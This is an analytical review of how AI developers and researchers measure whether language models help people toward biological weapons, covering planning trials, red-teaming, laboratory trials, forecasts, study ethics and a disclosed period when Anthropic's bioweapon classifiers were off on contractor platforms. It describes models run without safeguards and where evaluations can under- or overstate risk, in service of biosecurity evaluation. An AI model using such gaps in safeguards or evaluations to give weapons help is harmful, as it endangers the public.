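Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, no model could have reached the upper threshold, but Anthropic did not report the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that publishing some details could help attackers but doubt that the range of scores is one of them.

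The ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic thought it too close to the limit to rule out danger and applied its ASL-3 protections. Ho and Berg considered that precaution largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence in the industry's evaluations that AI could enable an amateur to build a weapon. The two judgements are compatible, since a company may reasonably take precautions against a danger it has been unable to rule out.

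Anthropic also gave biologists with PhD-level training the narrower task of writing a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. None of the participants in the Mythos Preview trial had a background in weapons or defence. The marking scheme had 18 checkpoints, and an error at any of them would make the procedure fail. The table shows the average results for people using each model.

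| Model | Days allowed | Score | Ratio to internet-only score | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | – | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | – | 4.3 |

The groups were small, with ten people using Opus 4.5, ten using Opus 4.6 and 12 using Mythos Preview. The internet-only groups had 11 people in the Opus 4.5 trial and six in the Mythos Preview trial. Mythos Preview users did significantly better than the six internet-only participants, but none produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol still had two critical failures. Opus 4.6 users made more critical errors on average than users of the older Opus 4.5, which may be due to chance or the shorter deadline rather than a worse model.

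Changing the deadline also affects the ratios. The figures for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 imply that people with only the internet scored about 27% in two days and about 34% in four. Between the two-day Opus 4 trial and the four-day Opus 4.5 trial, the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, while the absolute gain from the model rose from about 22 points to 33. Anthropic had preregistered a ratio above 2 as an important signal. Opus 4.5 fell just short, and a reader who saw only the ratio might think little had changed since Opus 4.

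An average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would also have been an important signal. By April 2026, Anthropic had lowered that threshold to 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met only the earlier threshold.

Anthropic had some reason for the change. It had called the old standard highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and had warned that the standard might change. If all 18 checkpoints were equally hard and errors were independent, about 0.6% of protocols would have no failures at the old standard's average of 4.5, compared with about 15% at the new standard's average of 1.8. In practice some people make fewer errors than others, so flawless protocols would be more common in both cases, but the new standard would still be much closer to a usable protocol. However, a threshold fixed in advance is supposed to stop a company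 from changing what counts as worrying as its models improve. Reporting the result against both standards would have avoided this problem.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol without a biologist. In five attempts, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Five attempts are too few to show that the biologists hindered the model, but the result fits what Zhang and colleagues found among novices.

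### Why a good grade is weak evidence

Anthropic stresses that the virus procedure is difficult even for experts, so someone whose written protocol earned a perfect score could still be far from able to carry it out. A marking scheme also covers only the errors its writers thought of, and some problems appear only when a person with particular equipment and a particular level of skill tries to follow the instructions.

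Graders also have little chance to learn whether their grades predict success. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained after forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, but no one carries out the weapons plans, so a grader who is consistently too generous may never find out. Adding graders helps average out individual quirks, but it won't correct an error they all share.

How a plan is written might influence its grade. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists, although the answers were slightly less clear. A plan in that style might look more complete than it is. Detailed marking schemes reduce this risk because graders have to look for specific content.

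Expert red-teaming has similar weaknesses. More than a dozen specialists probed Mythos Preview and gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Several specialists found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One of them cautioned that this might be partly because people find it harder to notice errors outside their own field.

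Grades can also understate the danger. Participants in the virus trial had 16 hours of working time and never tried their protocols. A real attacker might have months, and could try a step, describe what went wrong and ask the model again. A plan with four critical failures would fail as written, but a capable person might find and correct them while carrying it out, and the grade does not measure how hard that would be.

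In another trial, Anthropic had ten PhD-level biologists use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was both substantially improved by the model and likely to work. Reading the plans closely, they also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it, which is useful evidence about how the model fails. But like the Beam trial, this trial compared the model only with other models, so it can't measure total uplift.

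### Ten novices in a laboratory

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether AI could help people with physical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which the researchers chose as a safe stand-in for procedures that a malicious actor might use. Five people had only the internet, while the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had two attempts at the three-day procedure.

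On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. The researchers then found the intended product in samples from three people with the model and two without it. These differences are weak evidence that the model helped. Even for the largest, on the first attempt, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the model had no effect.

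The result is harder to interpret because an expert offered help when participants got stuck, which could include help writing another question for the model. This let the researchers see more of the procedure, but it probably hid some failures that would have stopped a person working alone. The laboratory also supplied the materials and equipment, so the pilot did not test whether anyone could have acquired them.

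The task was also too easy to reveal much uplift. Three of the five people without the model eventually completed it, which left room for only two more successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without a model. But if a task is so hard that nobody finishes it even with a model, the trial shows no difference in completion, however much the model helped with individual steps. To avoid this, they propose dividing the procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing an earlier segment. Researchers can then see which steps the model makes easier.

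Watching people work also revealed problems that a written test would probably miss. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. They argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that formal hypothesis tests make little sense. Their observations show the value of detailed description, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how much a model helps, and ten people are too few for a useful estimate. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, as researchers did in the trial with 153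 novices.

Their own rule of thumb also calls for larger groups. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest that at least 100 people use the model. The trial could then detect successes that happen about 1% of the time, though at that rate there is still a 37% chance that none of the 100 would succeed.

Ho and Berg warn that laboratory trials may overstate uplift if the stand-in task is too simple or if participants receive equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. The trials may also understate uplift, because real attackers could have more time and stronger motivation than the participants.

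### Which claims each method can support

Romero-Severson and colleagues don't think developers could run a laboratory study for every new model. They propose using one or more large laboratory studies to find which steps AI helps with, then building benchmarks around those steps. Developers could run the benchmarks on every model. This would connect benchmark scores more firmly to what people can do, but the connection would need regular checking, since a new model might help with steps that earlier models could not. Ho and Berg suggest repeating laboratory studies at intervals of, for example, six months.

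Until evaluators have established that connection, each method supports only a fairly narrow claim.

| Method | Time | How it can mislead | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Short enough to repeat on many versions of a model | High scores can overstate uplift; refusals and tight budgets can hide ability | The model answers these questions better or worse than experts did |
| Expert red-teaming | Often a few days | Ratings vary between experts, usually with no comparison group | Specialists found the model helpful in some areas and saw particular errors |
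| Question-answering trial | Hours per task, and up to months in total | Can understate what skilled users would get, and overstate readiness for physical work | Access to models raised these people's scores on these questions |
| Planning trial | Two to four days of planning in Anthropic's trials, plus grading | Good plans may fail in practice; flawed plans may be fixable | Access to the model improved written plans, in the graders' judgement |
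| Laboratory trial | Weeks to months | Easy tasks and supplied equipment can overstate uplift; short deadlines can understate it | Access to the model changed how many of these people completed this stand-in task |

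## A laboratory trial step by step: 153 novices in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a list of goals and almost no instructions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. When Hong and Kleinman reported the results in February 2026, the trial was the largest and longest laboratory test of uplift, with 15 times as many participants as the Los Alamos pilot.

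The models made no significant difference to the main result. Some people thought this confirmed that tacit knowledge holds novices back. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The two explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. A reanalysis in November 2026 produced some evidence for the second explanation.

### Who took part and what they could use

The researchers advertised the trial at universities in the Boston area, on social media and at community events. Adults could join if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.

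About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many had studied some biology and were novices mainly at practical work. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning, higher than roughly five in six people would score. They were probably closer to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than to the general public.

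All the participants took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the group with only the internet. The statistician's program used random numbers that a US government agency publishes, taken at times the researchers had registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the outcome.

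Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the assessors who tested their samples did not. Each participant used a pseudonym in the laboratory and labelled samples with a secret code. Two coordinators who had no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the assessors received them in batches that mixed the two groups. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

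The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert for help.

The other group had all of this and could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers. In an exit survey, four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

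### Five tasks with measurable results

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The first was to keep human cells alive and growing over several generations. The second, known as molecular cloning, was to assemble pieces of DNA into two specified rings. The third was to get cells to produce a virus. Participants also had a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, and a final task, measuring the amount of a particular RNA molecule in a sample.

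For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked and work on several tasks at once, but they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce the virus.

Each task had a standard for success and a lower standard, called a milestone, for partial progress. Laboratory instruments measured the results, for example by counting live cells, so graders did not have to guess whether a plan would work, as they do in planning trials.

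The researchers relaxed three standards. On the second day they eased the requirement for moving on from the warm-up, because too few people were meeting it. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, they cut the amount of DNA required to a fifth, to match the capacity of the purification kits. After the trial they cut the amount of virus required to a fifth, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original figure. They made all three changes before they knew which results came from which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group.

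The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, because failing any one of them would stop someone from making a virus.

### Small gains on most tasks, none on the main measure

Four of the 77 novices with access to AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access. The table gives each group's success rate on each task and the difference in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

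| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

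The clearest sign that the models helped was in cell culture. If the models had no effect, a gap that large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole period.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture gap was wider, at 80% to 63%, and statistically significant (*P* = 0.025). That comparison deserves less weight than the one in the table. People who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, so looking only at those who stayed loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers also tested four tasks without correcting for the added chance of a false positive. Under the Bonferroni correction that Amazon used, a result from any of the four tests would need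 a *P* value of 0.0125 or lower to be significant.

The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. Nine people in the internet group produced the virus, and five of those nine had also completed the other two core tasks. If skill at cloning were unrelated to skill at producing the virus, the expected number would be fewer than two. An average over all novices may therefore be a poor guide to the most able ones, who would also be the most dangerous if they were malicious.

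Hong and Kleinman then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which uses the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in participants' skill. This produced their ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. The same calculation gives an 86% probability that the AI models helped at all.

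The researchers decided on this analysis after the main results came in, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The ratio also applies to a single task. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9, and the trial does not support a compounding effect of that size.

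People with models seemed to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps estimated the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

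Some of this progress came from getting started sooner or at all. A novice has to learn what the terms mean and which materials to ask for, and a chatbot can shorten that stage considerably. The trial was too short to show whether an attacker with more than eight weeks would turn a head start into a finished product or get stuck at the same late step as everyone else.

Participants with models averaged 23 prompts a day. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. By the end, people with models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

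### Why the trial was underpowered

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Based on pilot work, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people with only the internet would complete the core tasks, compared with 40.4% of people with models. To detect a gap that large with the 90% power they wanted, they needed about 75 people in each group.

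Forecasters and experts also expected more success than occurred. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median predictions with the trial researchers' assumptions and the result.

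| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups of forecasters is noisy.

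The researchers assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, which was close to the actual 55%. Their assumptions for the other two core tasks were far too high. They expected 58.5% of the group to succeed at cloning, but 18% did, and they expected 42% to produce the virus, but 12% did.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky or unlucky participants could change the result. Hong and Kleinman calculated the trial's statistical power, given the internet group's actual success rate. If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the chance was 73%.

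Based on a standard formula, the trial would have needed about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part, to have 90% power to detect a doubling.

The trial is still good evidence against the gains that people had predicted. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups has an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points. The median forecasts implied a gain of 15 points, and the researchers had planned for almost 22. In these conditions, the models of mid-2025 very probably did not help novices that much. The trial does not settle whether they doubled a small chance of success.

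The trial also produced a better estimate of what novices can do without AI. According to METR, experts had disagreed a good deal about this. Five people with little or no experience and no teacher completed all three core tasks in eight weeks using the internet and a well-equipped laboratory, which is a small share but well above zero.

Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how the result affected their view of the danger. Before seeing it, their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for a hypothetical case in which a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those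 without. They evidently thought that novices' laboratory skills affected the risk, but that many other factors did too.

### Failures at the desk and failures at the bench

Among the core tasks, models seemed to help least with molecular cloning. Before starting any lab work, participants had to work out from DNA sequences which of 17 pieces would form the required rings, and choose a suitable method for joining them.

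If participants chose the right materials and then failed, their practical work would be the likely cause. The original data seemed to show this pattern. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of those 60 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 went on to make both rings correctly, an apparent success rate at the bench of 21%. The other 44 seemed to have had the right plan and failed to carry it out.

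A team from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans explain in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many people recorded as requesting the right pieces of DNA had also requested others, so a person could pass this step without knowing which pieces to use.

The team instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination of pieces, including the four whom the original researchers had identified. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked.

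| People with models | Original coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose wrong materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Had a workable choice but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

The number who succeeded is the same in both columns, but the reasons for failure differ. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed seemed to have failed during the lab work. Under the new coding, 31 of those 48 had a plan that could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out.

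Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench, because the people with wrong plans might also have failed at the practical work. Those with correct plans may have been more careful or more able. If the 31 people with wrong plans had received correct ones and succeeded at the same rate as the other 29, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. If none of the 31 could do the practical work, the total would have stayed at 12 even with correct plans.

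Another reason for caution is that the new coding depends on each person's last attempt. Someone might have started with the right pieces, made a mistake in the lab work, and then switched to the wrong pieces, thinking the plan was at fault. The new coding would count this as a planning failure, so it may exaggerate how often bad plans were the original problem.

These figures also cover only the group with models, so on their own they can't show whether people with only the internet chose wrongly less often. Hong and Kleinman had noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The models may have made people faster without making them more accurate, since people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but, at least by the original coding, did not reach a correct request more often.

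### How much tacit knowledge holds novices back

The reanalysis weakens one argument that tacit knowledge protects against AI-assisted attackers. From the original coding, a reader could conclude that the models had supplied the right information and novices still failed because they lacked practical skill, so a better model might not help much. But the models often gave the wrong answer when the task was to choose pieces of DNA from their sequences, a problem that a person can solve on paper without tacit knowledge.

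Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They object to using one term for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has described before. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it; weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure and recognise common problems; and years to learn to diagnose new kinds of failure.

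They think that the skills on this list that take longest to learn are real barriers, but that the simplest routes to misuse do not require them. As evidence that basic skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an engineering biology competition.

Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have teachers and competition teams have mentors, while a lone attacker might have neither. The trial is more relevant to that case because its participants worked without technical guidance. Its results give some support to both sides.

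The cell culture result supports Jia and colleagues. Cell culture requires clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and people normally learn both from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded anyway. Hong and Kleinman say that this success rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task difficult, although they used almost the same figure to plan the trial.

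The virus production results fit less well with the view that basic skills are enough. Fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded, even though the researchers supplied the DNA so that nobody had to succeed at cloning first. Some of those failures may have come from bad advice or lack of time, since the task opened only to people who had already managed to grow cells. Even in cloning, 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice failed. The superforecasters' low forecasts were also more accurate than the virologists' expectation that 30% would succeed without AI.

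Practical difficulty seems to have stopped many novices, though fewer than the original coding suggested, and the models' mistakes seem to have stopped many others. Researchers would have to examine failures in the other tasks in the same way to say how much each cause contributed to the main result.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when a prompt was poorly written, which matters for novices because they often don't know which details to include or how to describe a problem. The team concludes that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

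That is a reasonable prediction, but nobody in the reanalysis used the new advice in a laboratory. The original results also suggest a limit to what better cloning advice could achieve by itself. Only 14 of the 77 people with models produced the virus, so even if all 14 had also succeeded at cloning, at most 18% of the group would have completed all three core tasks. For a higher percentage to do so, the models would also have had to help more people with virus production, or save them enough time on cloning to make more attempts at producing the virus.

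An increase from 5% to 18% would still be large. The new rate would be nearly three times the internet group's, and the odds would be slightly more than triple. A trial of the same size would therefore have about a three in four chance of detecting the effect.

### What a repeat should change

Active Site intends to repeat the trial as models improve. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. If the 2026 prediction is right, another trial with 153 people would almost certainly find no significant difference on the main measure.

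More participants and a better choice of measure would both help. Hong and Kleinman recommend either larger pilot studies, to estimate success rates realistically before setting the sample size, or a longer trial that gives people time to finish. They also found effects on participants' progress through the steps that did not show up in final success rates. Researchers repeating the trial could make this progress a main measure from the start and register the analysis in advance.

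The reanalysis suggests recording which materials people use, as well as which they request. Researchers could then tell bad plans from bad practical work without working out a year later what happened. They would need to do this for both groups, and to record the first attempt as well as the last.

Participants may also need more practice with the models. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. This figure excludes Claude, for which the researchers lacked data. A repeat of the trial could give one group four hours of training and another several days. If the second group did much better, the 2025 result would partly reflect users' inexperience, and uplift could grow as people get used to AI even if the models stayed the same.

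Some limits would remain unless the researchers changed the tasks. The work in 2025 was easier than a real attempt would be because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. However, an attacker could use specialised biology software that participants did not have. Hong and Kleinman caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

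The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark until models score near its maximum, which may take only months.

At the same cost per person, a trial with 440 people in each group would cost about $11 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed and adding another model for participants to use is fairly simple. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. A team of four worked full-time for more than a year on the 2025 trial, including designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants.

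## Running a study without creating the harm it measures

An uplift study can do harm in several ways, one of which is teaching participants skills they could misuse. In the 2025 trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks practising laboratory techniques that are also used to make dangerous viruses, and a few became quite good at them. Researchers take precautions against each kind of harm, but most of these precautions make the study less like a real attack.

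| Possible harm | Usual precaution | Cost to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learn dangerous skills | Harmless stand-in tasks, kept separate from one another | Success rates are probably too high for a real attack, and uplift may be wrong in either direction |
| Participants write usable plans | Assigned scenarios, short sessions, graders who don't correct the plans | Nobody finds out whether the plans work, or exactly where they fail |
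| People use a model without safeguards | Small groups, supervised sessions, logs | Few participants with little practice, which can hide uplift |
| Records leak | Secure rooms and very few readers | Outsiders can't check the conclusion |
| A model acts outside the test | Isolation from the internet, monitoring | The model lacks tools that an attacker would give it, so it may score too low |

### Harmless tasks, kept apart

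Hong and Kleinman chose a virus and bacteria that do not cause disease for the 2025 trial. They also designed the tasks to be "chemically and biologically discontinuous", so that someone who completed all of them would not have followed a route to a dangerous virus.

Success rates in such a trial almost certainly overstate how often real attackers would succeed in the same amount of time. A mistake with harmless material sets a participant back a few days, but the same mistake with a dangerous pathogen could infect them, and the precautions against infection make every step slower and more awkward.

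The effect on uplift is harder to predict because an easier task raises the success rate in both groups. University courses and online videos cover harmless laboratory organisms best, so people with only the internet can find good help and a model has less to add. A model might help more with a dangerous organism whose literature is thinner and more scattered, or it might have gaps in its own knowledge of that organism. On balance, the harmless stand-in probably understates uplift, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle this.

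Stand-in tasks can also mislead when the model has its safeguards on. A question about a harmless organism is less likely to set off a filter, so participants may get help that an attacker would not. Hong and Kleinman avoided this problem by using models without safety classifiers, so their result applies to a less restricted tool than most people can use.

Testing the stages of an attack separately can misstate how much a model helps with the whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten independent stages, and people pass each stage 50% of the time without a model and 60% with one. A trial of the separate stages would show a gain of ten percentage points and a ratio of 1.2. For the whole attack, success would rise from about 0.1% to 0.6%, a gain of only half a percentage point but a ratio of about six. Applying the trial's ratio to the whole attack would greatly understate the model's effect,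 while applying its percentage-point gain would greatly overstate it.

Real stages aren't independent, since the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks in 2025. This would weaken the compounding. Testing tasks separately also leaves out the work of connecting them, such as judging whether the product of one stage is good enough for the next. Hong and Kleinman warn against concluding that their participants could have completed a whole project or set up a working laboratory.

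Supplying the laboratory and materials kept novices from learning how to buy them, but it also removed a barrier that would stop some attackers. The trial therefore overstates the uplift in a real attack if few people can get past that barrier even with a model's help, and understates it if a model is good at helping people find equipment or cheaper substitutes. Participants had to choose their own materials from the inventory, so the trial could test whether they knew what they needed, but not whether they could get it.

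A simulation avoids teaching anyone laboratory skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra planned and carried out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to operate instruments, interpret data and recover from mistakes. The score probably overstates the model's ability, because the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility and a simulated experiment can go wrong only in ways its programmers thought of. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

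### Participants, graders and their plans

More than 2,000 people registered for Amazon's planning trial. They completed a survey about their citizenship, age, military and organisational affiliation, and education, and the researchers then vetted everyone by hand. Gupta and colleagues describe the vetting as establishing whether people knew the right amount of science, and don't mention a check on whether anyone might misuse what they learned. The entry requirements for the 2025 laboratory trial don't include a background check either.

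That seems reasonable for the laboratory trial, because someone who wants to learn how to grow cells can take a course. The argument for a security check is stronger for a planning trial that gives people a frontier model and six hours to work out how to injure at least 100 others. The check probably wouldn't reduce the trial's validity much. It would exclude people whose motives resemble an attacker's, but the trial measures what people with a certain education can do, and there's no obvious reason why trustworthy students would be much better or worse at the task.

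Because Amazon assigned the weapon and the target, the trial produced many plans for four scenarios instead of hundreds of different ideas for attacks. If the model would have helped people choose a better weapon, this precaution made the measured uplift too low. The model also had a false name during the trial, so participants could not find out which model had helped them, or who developed it, and tell others.

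The graders were told to estimate how good each plan was without supplying missing details or recording which steps were wrong. Gupta and colleagues explain this rule by what the scoring required, but it is also a sensible security measure. If dozens of specialists had annotated the plans, the file would have become a set of corrected plans.

A low score doesn't show why a plan would fail. In the reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial, researchers used notebooks and conversations to revise the explanation for many failures, which they could not have done with scores alone. After Amazon's trial, the highest-priority recommendation was to investigate where and why the model had helped people create radiological plans. The researchers could search the 6,829 conversations with the model that they still had, but keeping such an archive creates a security problem.

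OpenAI studied a more sensitive question under tighter restrictions. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, in a secure environment, and try to get dangerous information that wasn't public. No details left the testing group. According to the passage Turner quotes, the experts found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

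Two specialists probably learn less that is dangerous than two novices would, because they already know the field. However, OpenAI had them use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. Experts can't fully set aside what they know, so they may notice a promising hint that a beginner would miss, which would make the model seem more useful to beginners than it is. If the real worry is a determined specialist, who would push the model much harder, the simple prompts make it seem less useful than it is. Outsiders can't judge which error matters more because they have only the verdict.

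### Ethics boards and security advisers

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board decides whether research on people is ethical, including whether participants understand the risks, consent freely and can leave. One board approved the 2025 laboratory trial, whose participants could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent.

Institutional review boards are poorly placed to judge a study's danger to people outside it. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation for research on people, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. This keeps boards from blocking studies because they dislike the likely effect on public policy. It also lets a board approve an uplift study without asking whether the published findings would help an attacker. Biosafety committees have a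 similar gap. They review laboratory hazards, so they can approve a study that uses harmless materials even if its findings would help an attacker.

Hong and Kleinman therefore added an advisory board with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security. Its ten members advised on the design and considered the ethical risks of publication before authorising it, so people other than the researchers had some power to stop a dangerous paper.

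The board also gave the funders a say in the decision to publish, because the Frontier Model Forum and the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. Hong and Kleinman say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and there is no sign that either funder influenced the decision to publish. But the Forum's members build the models that the trial tested, and a finding of large uplift would have been awkward for them. Future boards could keep funders' representatives as technical advisers and leave the decision about publication to the other board members.

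Gupta and colleagues mention neither an ethics board nor a security advisory board. Amazon may have had the study reviewed, but readers can't tell who weighed the danger of asking 527 people to plan attacks, or what that person had the authority to stop.

### Eleven months without biological filters

An uplift trial may give a few dozen people access to a model without safeguards. Developers also pay many more contractors to talk to models and rate the answers. A mistake in that work exposed Anthropic's models on a far larger scale than any trial has.

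The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's August disclosure that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers described in its CB-1 threshold.

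A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, the missing blocking was much harder to find. In the 2025 laboratory trial, participants also used models without classifiers, but on the researchers' laptops, in supervised sessions, with software recording their use.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

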